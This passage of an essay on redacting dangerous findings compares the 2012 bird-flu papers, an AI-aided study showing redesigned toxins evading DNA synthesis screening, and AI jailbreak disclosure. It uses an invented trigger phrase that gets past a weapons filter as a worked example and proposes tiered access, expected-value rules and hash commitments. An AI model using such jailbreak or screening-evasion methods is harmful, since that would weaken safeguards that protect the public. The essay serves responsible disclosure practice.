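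The minority thought Fouchier's modified viruses appeared as pathogenic as the natural strain, which would make his paper dangerous right away. They were less concerned about Kawaoka's paper because he had worked with less virulent strains. They also doubted that the benefits would come soon, because wild viruses might evolve along other paths and existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain in real time. Looking for the laboratory mutations might even distract people from more important ones.

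The two groups had read the same paper but disagreed about how sick the virus would make its host. More experiments might have settled that scientific question, whereas the value of international cooperation is a matter of judgment.

Between December and March, the board gained a clearer account of the danger and better evidence that the details would be useful. Both researchers had used well-known techniques, which were no harder to copy in March than in December. The board's default was to publish unless someone could directly misuse the information to cause significant harm in the near term, or unless the risk was too great for any benefit to justify. In the majority's view, neither paper now met either condition for withholding.

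Some members may also have voted for publication partly because they had no legal way to share the papers selectively, and not because they thought the details were safe. One member said after the meeting that the board would have preferred to stick to its advice to redact, according to CTV News. This is only one member's account, but it fits the board's plea in the same report for a way to give sensitive findings to people with "a legitimate need to know".

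The board still supported some redaction. It advised Fouchier not to add anything that would enable someone to build a virus that was both highly pathogenic and airborne. This advice is narrower than a rule against publishing details about H5N1, and an editor could apply it sentence by sentence. OpenAI's redactions in the GPT-4 system card, by comparison, depended mostly on the subject.

### The flaw in DNA screening

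DNA synthesis companies make DNA to order for laboratories and check orders for sequences that could be dangerous. In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether AI could redesign a known toxin so that the companies' software would miss it. They generated thousands of variants of ricin on a computer and asked companies to test whether their screening would catch them. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reported that nearly all the potentially harmful variants passed screening at four companies.

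At the workshop, a White House biosecurity official who had read their paper advised them not to distribute it. They shared it quietly with a few contacts and formed a group, modeled on the emergency teams that handle software flaws, to fix the problem. On a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann recalled that all the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two.

A patch that caught variants of ricin might still have missed other toxins. The team therefore generated variants of 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and the rest from viruses, and compared the screening tools before and after the changes. In about July 2024 they disclosed the flaw and the fix to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members now include more than 40 companies and organizations in 10 countries. Many of these companies compete with each other, but they had worked together on screening since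 2010.

Waiting until July kept the flaw secret while the team checked that the patch worked more broadly. The risk was that any company outside the group that used its own software, or an old version of someone else's, might have remained exposed without knowing it. James Diggans, who worked on the project and chairs the consortium, said its members were glad the team had kept the flaw secret until there was a solution.

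The team posted an early version of the paper as a preprint in December 2024, and *Science* published the final version on October 2, 2025. Wittmann said they wrote the first paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent one and a half to two years deciding what to include and how to release it. By comparison, Google Project Zero normally publishes the details of a software flaw 30 days after the patch.

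Some of the delay was probably worthwhile, because the final paper contained much more information than the preprint. But by the time it came out, the AI tools the team had tested were two years old, and Diggans was already asking whether the screening still worked against newer ones. The updated software had also missed a small fraction of the variants from the start, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

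### Who can see the missing data

Experts gave the team contradictory advice about what to publish. Some wanted nothing released because misuse could be catastrophic, while others argued that nobody could build defenses without the details. The journal's peer reviewers then asked for some of the sensitive material the team had withheld.

Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, helped find a compromise. She and her colleagues asked what a would-be misuser could do with each item, and whether publishing it would add to the risk when anyone could already download AI tools for designing proteins. This was a test of uplift, and it allowed them to publish more than they had first intended. They restricted access to three kinds of material:

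- the redesigned protein sequences, which could save a misuser the work of generating them;
- the same sequences with a record of which ones the screening had caught, which would be considerably more useful to a misuser;
- the code, which others could use to check the results or improve screening, but also to produce more variants.

Horvitz (2025) explains in *When AI Meets Biology* that applicants must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts decides, and successful applicants agree not to disclose what they receive. An endowment supports the scheme. People without a recognizable institution can still apply if they have a good explanation, and IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply. Everyone else can read the paper, including its conclusions, so much less is kept secret than under the NDAs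 in the private AI biology bounties.

The scheme is weakest on when secrecy should end. IBBIS can declassify the material "when risks subside", but Horvitz gives no date for a review, and in the podcast he described the gatekeeping as perpetual. Diggans has suggested repeating the study every six months to keep up with newer tools. Each repeat would also be a good time to review the restrictions, because the team would learn whether current software catches the old variants.

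Such a review would need to consider whether the redesigned proteins work. The team had predicted their shapes on a computer but had not made them. CAISI summarizes a separate laboratory study that tested this kind of redesign on safe proteins. Wittmann, Horvitz and Diggans also took part in it. In that study, AI could produce proteins with similar predicted shapes, but it could not reliably keep a given protein active while avoiding detection. This suggests that the withheld sequences are less dangerous than the screening results alone would imply. Some may still be harmful, though, and a misuser would need only one that worked.

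One scientist, commenting for Science Media Centre Spain, saw the decision to withhold the software as further evidence that such defenses are weak. This is partly fair, because a strong screening system would still work if everyone knew how to test it. But no one had such a system in 2025. Publishing the code would have immediately given a shortcut to anyone who wanted to misuse it, and researchers who wanted to improve the screening could already apply for access.

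### Would the scheme have worked for bird flu?

In 2012 the board had to advise on papers that were already at the journals, and it had no way to give different readers different amounts of detail. The DNA screening team set up such a system before publication, though only for one paper. Its members also controlled their own data, so no government had to persuade them to withhold it. Alexanian said IBBIS was discussing similar arrangements with other researchers, but this is still far from the general mechanism the board wanted the US government to set up.

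An IBBIS-style scheme would have solved only part of the bird flu problem. A DNA company can install a patch without seeing the dangerous sequences, so very few people need access to them. But in flu surveillance, the people looking for a mutation have to know what it is. Laboratories in many countries, including places where the virus was common, would have needed the list. A short list with that many readers would be hard to keep secret, and one leak would have ended the redaction.

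The board did disclose more about its disagreements. Its report gives the votes and the minority's objections, so outsiders can see that a third of the voting members considered Fouchier's paper too dangerous to publish. Horvitz and Alexanian have described in general terms the conflicting advice they received, but readers can't tell how many experts took each side or whether any still object to the result.

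### How long the danger lasts

Jailbreaks are more like the DNA screening flaw than the bird flu papers, because a company can often block a jailbreak with an update. But some parts of a single finding may stay dangerous much longer than others. The durations in this table are rough inferences.

| Detail | What could make it less dangerous | Likely duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mutations that help a flu virus spread | Effective vaccines or widespread immunity | Indefinite |
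| Redesigned toxin sequences | Screening that catches them at every company | Years, if some companies are slow to update |
| Record of which sequences passed | New software that changes the results | Until companies replace the tested versions |
| Code for redesigning proteins | Better public tools, which would leave it with little uplift | Perhaps a few years |
| Jailbreak prompt | An update to the model or its filters | Until the update; indefinite on downloaded copies |
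| Correct weapon instructions from a model | Controls on materials and equipment | Indefinite |

A prompt can also become dangerous again if it works on a new model. The text it produced needs a separate redaction decision, because it may stay dangerous after the prompt stops working.

Deciding whether to publish that text is usually easier than the board's decision in 2012. The bird flu details were a scientific discovery that might have helped prevent a pandemic. A chatbot's instructions for making a toxin are mainly evidence that its safeguards failed, and readers can learn that from a success rate and a short description. If a model produced a new and useful biological result, the argument for sharing it with specialists would be much stronger.

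A model's answer may also be wrong, whereas Fouchier and Kawaoka had tested their viruses in animals. An expert can check the answer, but a misuser who has the instructions and knows that an expert confirmed them no longer has to guess whether they would work. The DNA screening team restricted its test results for much the same reason. A developer can safely publish an expert's verdict if it keeps the instructions secret, but it should be much more careful about confirming instructions that have already leaked.

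AI red-teaming also produces far more findings. The board met for two days to consider two papers, while a single open contest can produce tens of thousands of successful attacks. No committee could review each attack as carefully, so a developer would have to reserve expert review for the few outputs that might contain working instructions for a weapon.

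## When a redaction is justified

A developer that cuts a passage for the sake of safety relies on an argument with four premises, even if nobody has written it down:

1. The passage would give a misuser uplift.
2. Publication would put it in the hands of misusers who would otherwise lack it.
3. The harm would outweigh the passage's value to defenders and the public.
4. No milder measure would do.

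A redaction is justified only if all four conditions are met. For example, OpenAI removed a website's name from the money-laundering workflow in the GPT-4 system card, and that redaction probably doesn't meet the first condition.

### Who could use the passage

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes several kinds of dangerous information. Specific data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, and so can a general idea that a capable person could develop without further help. Drawing attention to the most potent ways to do harm can also be dangerous, because somebody who wants to do harm has many options and would otherwise face a long search.

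When a passage's contents are already public, the case for redacting it should rest on how far it narrows the search for someone seeking to cause harm. A sentence saying that some toxins are easier to make than others narrows the search very little, whereas a list of the five that most worried a panel of experts would narrow it a great deal, even if all five were in textbooks. This test is more useful than the usual argument that repeating public information draws attention to it. That argument is correct, but it could justify cutting almost anything, since every mention of a danger draws some attention to it.

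Uplift also depends on the reader's ability. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that a publication makes the most difference to people who can apply it but couldn't have discovered it themselves. They call this range the "Goldilocks zone". The zone is very wide for a jailbreak prompt. It is much narrower for a laboratory protocol, because beginners can't carry out the steps and the best specialists could work them out unaided.

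AI agents may be widening the range of outputs that justify redaction. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, suggests that agents combined with biological tools may have abilities that evaluators would miss if they tested either alone. A protocol that is useless to a beginner today might become usable once an agent can plan the work and operate the software. An expert who judges that a passage gives little uplift should therefore record the date and which tools she assumed a misuser would have.

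### Whether misusers would get it anyway

Redaction prevents nothing if the people who would misuse the information already have it or soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe note that, even without the publication, misusers might discover it themselves, get it from each other, or get it from someone else who publishes it. The case for redaction is weaker if discovery or sharing is likely. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against thinking only of the most capable attackers. A lone criminal might not find a jailbreak that a government's hackers could find in an afternoon.

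The possibility that someone else will publish is harder to deal with. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students at Brown University then built and released their own version, partly to show that holding the model back was futile.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard the argument that someone else might publish a finding anyway, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Suppose ten people find the same jailbreak, and each publishes it because the other nine might. The prompt gets out even if all ten would have preferred to keep it private.

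This advice seems right for anyone who writes rules for many finders, such as a contest organizer. It is less convincing for a single researcher who knows that another team is about to publish the same prompt. She might persuade them to wait, but if she can't, redacting the prompt from her own report protects nobody once they have published it.

Secrecy can also draw attention to a passage. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Announcing that a jailbreak is too dangerous to print could have a similar effect. This is a reason to keep redactions plain and routine, but not to hide them.

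### What defenders and the public would lose

Publishing a flaw helps defenders only if they can act on it. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software flaws, which vendors can often patch in weeks, with a weakness in master-key systems. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.

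A jailbreak of a chatbot on a developer's server is more like the software flaw, and a jailbreak of a downloaded model is more like the weakness in the locks. Instructions for a weapon are more dangerous to publish than either, because knowing how to build a weapon may be of almost no use in defending against it. Shevlane and Dafoe make this point about nuclear weapons, where a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

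"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) tentatively concludes that publishing AI research will harm security more often than publishing software flaws does. This is mainly because AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. The paper was about research such as text generators, and was written before developers had public chatbots to defend. Its reasoning applies well to a finding about voice cloning, but rather badly to a jailbreak that a developer can block.

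They also deliberately leave out the benefits of openness unrelated to security, including better public oversight of science. Most of the value of publishing a failure rate comes from oversight, because the rate helps customers decide whether to buy the model and regulators decide whether to investigate. Someone who counted only the effects on attackers and defenders would withhold too many failure rates.

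Bostrom warns that each convenient exception also weakens the general habit of truthful reporting. He thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing. However, he leaves open whether society should restrict some areas of knowledge more than it does.

### A rule with invented numbers

These considerations lead to a simple rule. Withhold a detail if

*p* × *H* > *V*

where *p* is the chance of misuse that publication would add, *H* is the harm the misuse would do, and *V* is the value lost by withholding the detail. The chance has to be the *added* chance. If misuse has a probability of 3% without publication and 3.1% with it, *p* is 0.1%.

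The imaginary developer from earlier has a weapons filter that fails when someone types "the heron left at noon" before a question. In this example, a serious misuse would do $10 billion of harm. This figure and all the others in the table are invented, and a different unit would work as well for readers who are uncomfortable putting a dollar value on deaths.

| Detail | Added chance of misuse | Expected harm | Value lost by withholding | Decision | Error in the chance that would reverse it |
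| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The phrase, while it works | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | Withhold | More than 20 times too high |
| The phrase, after a fix | 1 in 1,000,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | Publish | More than 5 times too low |
| A usable answer about a weapon | 1 in 20,000 | $500,000 | $5,000 | Withhold | More than 100 times too high |
| The failure rate, 31 of 50 | 1 in 2,000,000 | $5,000 | $200,000 | Publish | More than 40 times too low |

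The phrase has fairly low public value because the developer can send it privately to other companies that need it. The weapon answer has hardly any public value because the failure rate already shows that the filter failed. The failure rate is the most valuable detail because customers, regulators and researchers can all use it.

### How doubt can reverse the answer

Nobody can estimate chances this small with much accuracy. An expert could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which would reverse the decision about the fixed phrase but not the other three. The rule is useful partly because it shows which decisions depend on guesswork.

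The decision about the fixed phrase depends mostly on whether the fix really works. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that it does. In the other 10% of cases, a close variant still gets past the filter, and publication is as dangerous as it was before. The expected harm is then

0.9 × $10,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $109,000

This is more than the $50,000 that publication is worth, so the developer should withhold the phrase after all, even though it thinks the fix probably works. With these numbers, it would have to be about 96% sure that the fix works before publishing. Having testers try a few hundred variants could make it more certain, and would be more useful than arguing over whether the original chance was one in a million.

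A developer could also apparently use this rule to justify withholding anything, by imagining a large enough disaster. If the developer imagines a pandemic that does $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm from publishing the failure rate rises from $5,000 to $5 million. That is well above $200,000, so the rule favors secrecy.

This result depends on two mistakes. The first is keeping the same probability for a much worse event, although a number without any instructions is very unlikely to cause a pandemic. The second is leaving the value of publication unchanged. If publishing the failure rate leads the developer to repair its filter, and the repair reduces the probability of the same pandemic by one in a million, publication is worth $10 million. As Shevlane and Dafoe write, greater potential harm amplifies the consequences of disclosure, good or bad. For the worst disasters, the decision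 therefore depends on whether publication is more likely to cause one or to prevent one.

### Milder measures, in order of preference

The rule compares full publication only with complete silence. A developer should also estimate the value and expected harm of each option in between. Suppose it described the heron attack only as "an irrelevant phrase before each question". If this kept $30,000 of the value and added a one-in-a-million chance of misuse, the net benefit would be $20,000. Withholding everything would have a net benefit of zero, and publishing the phrase while it still worked would cause a net harm of $950,000.

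The following order puts first the measures that let an ordinary reader check the most:

1. **Delay.** Everyone eventually gets the whole passage. Delay suits a jailbreak that the developer can fix, but it does nothing for correct weapon instructions.
2. **Harmless substitute.** Readers can follow the whole method at once on a safe target, as they could with the leukemia drug in the GPT-4 card. A substitute can't show whether a model would answer a dangerous question.
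3. **Description.** The developer reports the type of attack, the number of attempts and the success rate. Readers learn a good deal but have to trust the summary.
4. **Tiered access.** Specialists can check the evidence, though the public can't. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely.
5. **Outside review.** One trusted reader sees the full text and publishes an opinion. Used alone, this gives the public the least evidence.

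A developer can combine these. Outside review is a poor substitute for publication, but it is a very useful addition to a description, particularly one the developer wrote.

A developer can also limit a disclosure tier to too few people. Anthropic first kept findings from its Mythos cybersecurity model among the partners in the Project Glasswing program. Quartz (2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic let the partners share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public under the norms of responsible disclosure. A rule meant to keep information from attackers can also keep it from people who are responsible for vulnerable software but don't belong to such a program.

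### Levels of detail for biology tests

The most specific proposal for tiered access to AI test results is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). It covers red teaming, question sets and uplift studies.

| Readers | What they would receive |
| --- | --- |
| Public | The research question, the type of test, the participants' expertise, the models tested, a safe example, the main results and the study's limitations |
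| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full descriptions of the feared misuse, detailed methods and detailed interpretation of the results |
| Those directly responsible, such as the developer, the evaluator and security agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets |

The Forum recommends sharing a specific vulnerability with a wider audience once the developer has patched it, or after a preset time such as 12 months. A time limit discourages developers from keeping vulnerabilities secret indefinitely, but if a jailbreak still works after a year, the developer should publish only that the flaw remains unfixed.

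The proposal has a gap when an attack works on several companies' models. Other developers belong to the trusted networks, where they could learn that some model is exploitable, but not which model or by what method. The Forum doesn't list them among the parties who should get the specifics, so they couldn't test their own models for the same problem. Adding affected developers to the private group would solve this.

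The Forum also lets some items move between levels depending on the results. For example, it recommends against naming a model if the tests uncover a vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk. Some experts it consulted want developers to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, while researchers who find such an ability might publish little beyond the overall risk level.

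There is a good reason to withhold more when testing finds that a model is dangerous, since the details are more useful to misusers. But under such a rule, the public would see the most evidence when the results were good. Readers who knew the rule might also guess the result from a missing model name. It would be better to decide before testing which figures to publish whatever the outcome, and let only the release of prompts and outputs depend on the result.

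A newer standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to this. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests, written after consultation with 23 experts. It asks developers to report the number of questions, the uncertainty in the scores, any notable disagreements about what the results mean, what score would count as evidence of a dangerous ability, and whether they chose that score before running the test. The criteria are designed for sets of test questions, and the paper warns that red teaming may need others, but nearly all the items listed here would apply to the heron attack.

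Under STREAM, a developer can omit sensitive details and still get full credit only if it confirms in the report that an independent party received them, and that party supplies a statement about them. The Forum's tiers don't include such a check. Several STREAM authors work for METR or SecureBio, which do outside evaluations and might benefit if such checks became common. But any credible reviewer would need similar expertise, so this potential benefit is not a reason to reject the checks.

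### Proving later what a withheld text said

Even with outside review, if a developer publishes a redacted passage three years later, readers can't tell whether the developer has changed the text. A cryptographic hash of the passage, published with the redacted report, can let them check.

A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. SHA-3-512 always produces 512 bits, usually written as 128 letters and digits. The same text always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work backward from the string to an unpredictable text, or to find two texts with the same string. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a secret passage today and the passage later, and anyone can then hash the passage and check that the strings match.

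Short texts need extra protection. If the developer hashed only "31 of 50", a reader could hash all 51 possible results, from "0 of 50" to "50 of 50", and find the match in less than a second. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random string to the text before hashing it and keeps that string secret until revealing the text.

Anthropic (2026) publishes hashes for flaws that Claude finds in other people's software. On November 2, 2026, its public ledger contained 7,349 of them. Before Anthropic tells the software's maintainers about a flaw, the ledger shows only a hash and a date. After telling them, Anthropic adds its assessment of the flaw's severity. When the disclosure period ends, it names the affected project and the type of flaw. Readers can then download the details and compare the hashes, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains.

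The hashed details include a separate hash of the working attack. Anthropic can therefore reveal its description of a flaw while keeping the attack secret. If it later changed either one, the hashes would no longer match. A developer could do the same with a jailbreak by including a hash of the prompt in the report, then publishing a hash of the whole report.

A dated list can be useful to outsiders even before the text comes out. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity counted ten undisclosed findings that had passed Anthropic's stated 90-day period and another 168 that were due to pass it soon. He also thought the exceptions in Anthropic's policy made its practical deadlines unclear. He was writing for VulnCheck, a security company, but anyone with the ledger could repeat his count.

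A matching hash proves only that the text is the same one the developer hashed. The text may still be false or omit the worst result, and the redaction may be unjustified. The developer can also refuse to reveal the text. A dishonest developer could hash two versions, one listing 31 failures and the other 3, and later reveal whichever suited it. Anthropic's ledger partly guards against this because withdrawn entries stay listed and are marked as withdrawn.

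The date also needs outside evidence, because Anthropic takes the "date committed" in its ledger from its own records and says it can be earlier than the date on which it computed or first listed the hash. An outsider's copy is better evidence. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, posted the dashboard's count to a public security mailing list on May 23, when it stood at 1,596 disclosed flaws in 281 projects. If somebody had posted the hashes in the same way, the post would show that Anthropic had not invented them after that date.

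The public may never see the text of a redacted output that contains correct weapon instructions. A hash would still let an auditor or a court confirm that the copy in the developer's files is the one it redacted. This would strengthen California's rule that developers keep redacted information for five years, because keeping a copy doesn't prove that it is the original.

### Evidence of the developer's own failure

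The calculation so far assumes an honest estimate, but a developer has a strong interest in the answer when the passage shows that its own safeguards failed. Bostrom counts embarrassment as an information hazard too, since disclosure can badly damage a company's reputation. He also notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, which gives outsiders reason to be skeptical when insiders insist on secrecy.

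Suppose the imaginary developer expects to lose $3 million in sales if it publishes its failure rate. If it counted that loss as a harm, it would withhold the number. It shouldn't count the loss, because those customers would be making a better-informed choice, which is one of the reasons for publishing. A company's embarrassment should count only if it leads to harm to other people.

It is easy to write a rule that excludes the $3 million, but the developer can get the same result by changing another number. If it estimated the added chance of misuse at one in 40,000 instead of one in two million, the expected harm would rise to $250,000, which would justify withholding the failure rate under the rule. Nobody could prove the estimate wrong. The people who made it might not be lying, since anxious employees a week before a launch could sincerely believe that publishing the failure rate was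 dangerous.

The best protection is to have people with no stake in the launch decide what to redact. When that isn't possible, the developer should publish evidence of its own failures by default, and redact a detail only if it can explain specifically how someone would misuse it. It could explain this for the heron phrase in one sentence, but for the failure rate it would struggle to offer more than the general claim that bad news attracts attackers.

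Finders have a conflict of interest too. A researcher who wants credit for a jailbreak has reason to underestimate the danger of publishing it, so the same presumption shouldn't apply to the jailbreak prompt.

Too much openness might make employees less candid. Bostrom cites a study that found that publishing detailed transcripts of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee meetings seemed to stifle dissent and reduce the quality of debate. If safety staff expected to see their doubts in a newspaper, some would stop writing them down. But a developer can publish a test result and say that its staff disagreed about it without publishing their emails or names.

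### What a redaction notice should contain

Readers need enough information about a cut to judge whether the four premises are plausible, so the notice should begin with what kind of material is missing and how much. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues label the two longest cuts with what is missing, such as four steps of a protocol, and roughly how many words. They also report how difficult the sample question is compared with the rest of the test, so readers can judge whether it is typical.

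The notice should next give a reason that links the redaction to a specific harm and separates safety concerns from commercial interests. The phrase "sensitive information" does neither. If both kinds of reason apply, the notice should state which would justify the redaction on its own.

Readers also need to know who decided on the redaction, because a safety officer's judgment deserves more trust than that of someone responsible for sales. They should know who else saw the full text and whether that person agreed. An outside reviewer who relied on secret evidence should show where, as METR tried to do in its 2025 review of Anthropic's first sabotage report.

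The notice also needs a date for reviewing the redaction, since a jailbreak may stop working and public tools may surpass a secret method. For weapon instructions, the review might take place every few years and usually leave the redaction in place. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers only to describe the kind of material redacted and justify the redaction, so a developer could comply without disclosing who decided on the redaction, who checked it or when it might be lifted.

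For the heron phrase, the imaginary developer could write:

> We removed nine words from this sentence. They describe an attack that still works on this model and that anyone could copy. We made the cut for public safety and have no commercial reason for it. Our head of safeguards, who does not set launch dates, made the decision on March 3. Two outside reviewers, named in the appendix, read the full sentence and agreed. We will review the cut on June 1, or sooner if the attack stops working. The hash of the full sentence is in the appendix.

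This would be too long to repeat for every cut in a large report, but developers can group similar cuts. Sato, who works at METR, listed several kinds of cut in an online comment about one of METR's reports on an OpenAI model. The cuts included details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He added that none of them had affected METR's conclusions or tone. The list revealed nothing dangerous, and readers would have found it more easily in the report itself.

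Some redaction notices will draw attention to a weakness, and sometimes even naming the kind of material withheld would reveal too much. The developer can then describe the material vaguely and explain why. It can still say who made the decision, who checked it and when they will review it, because those details are of little use to someone planning misuse.
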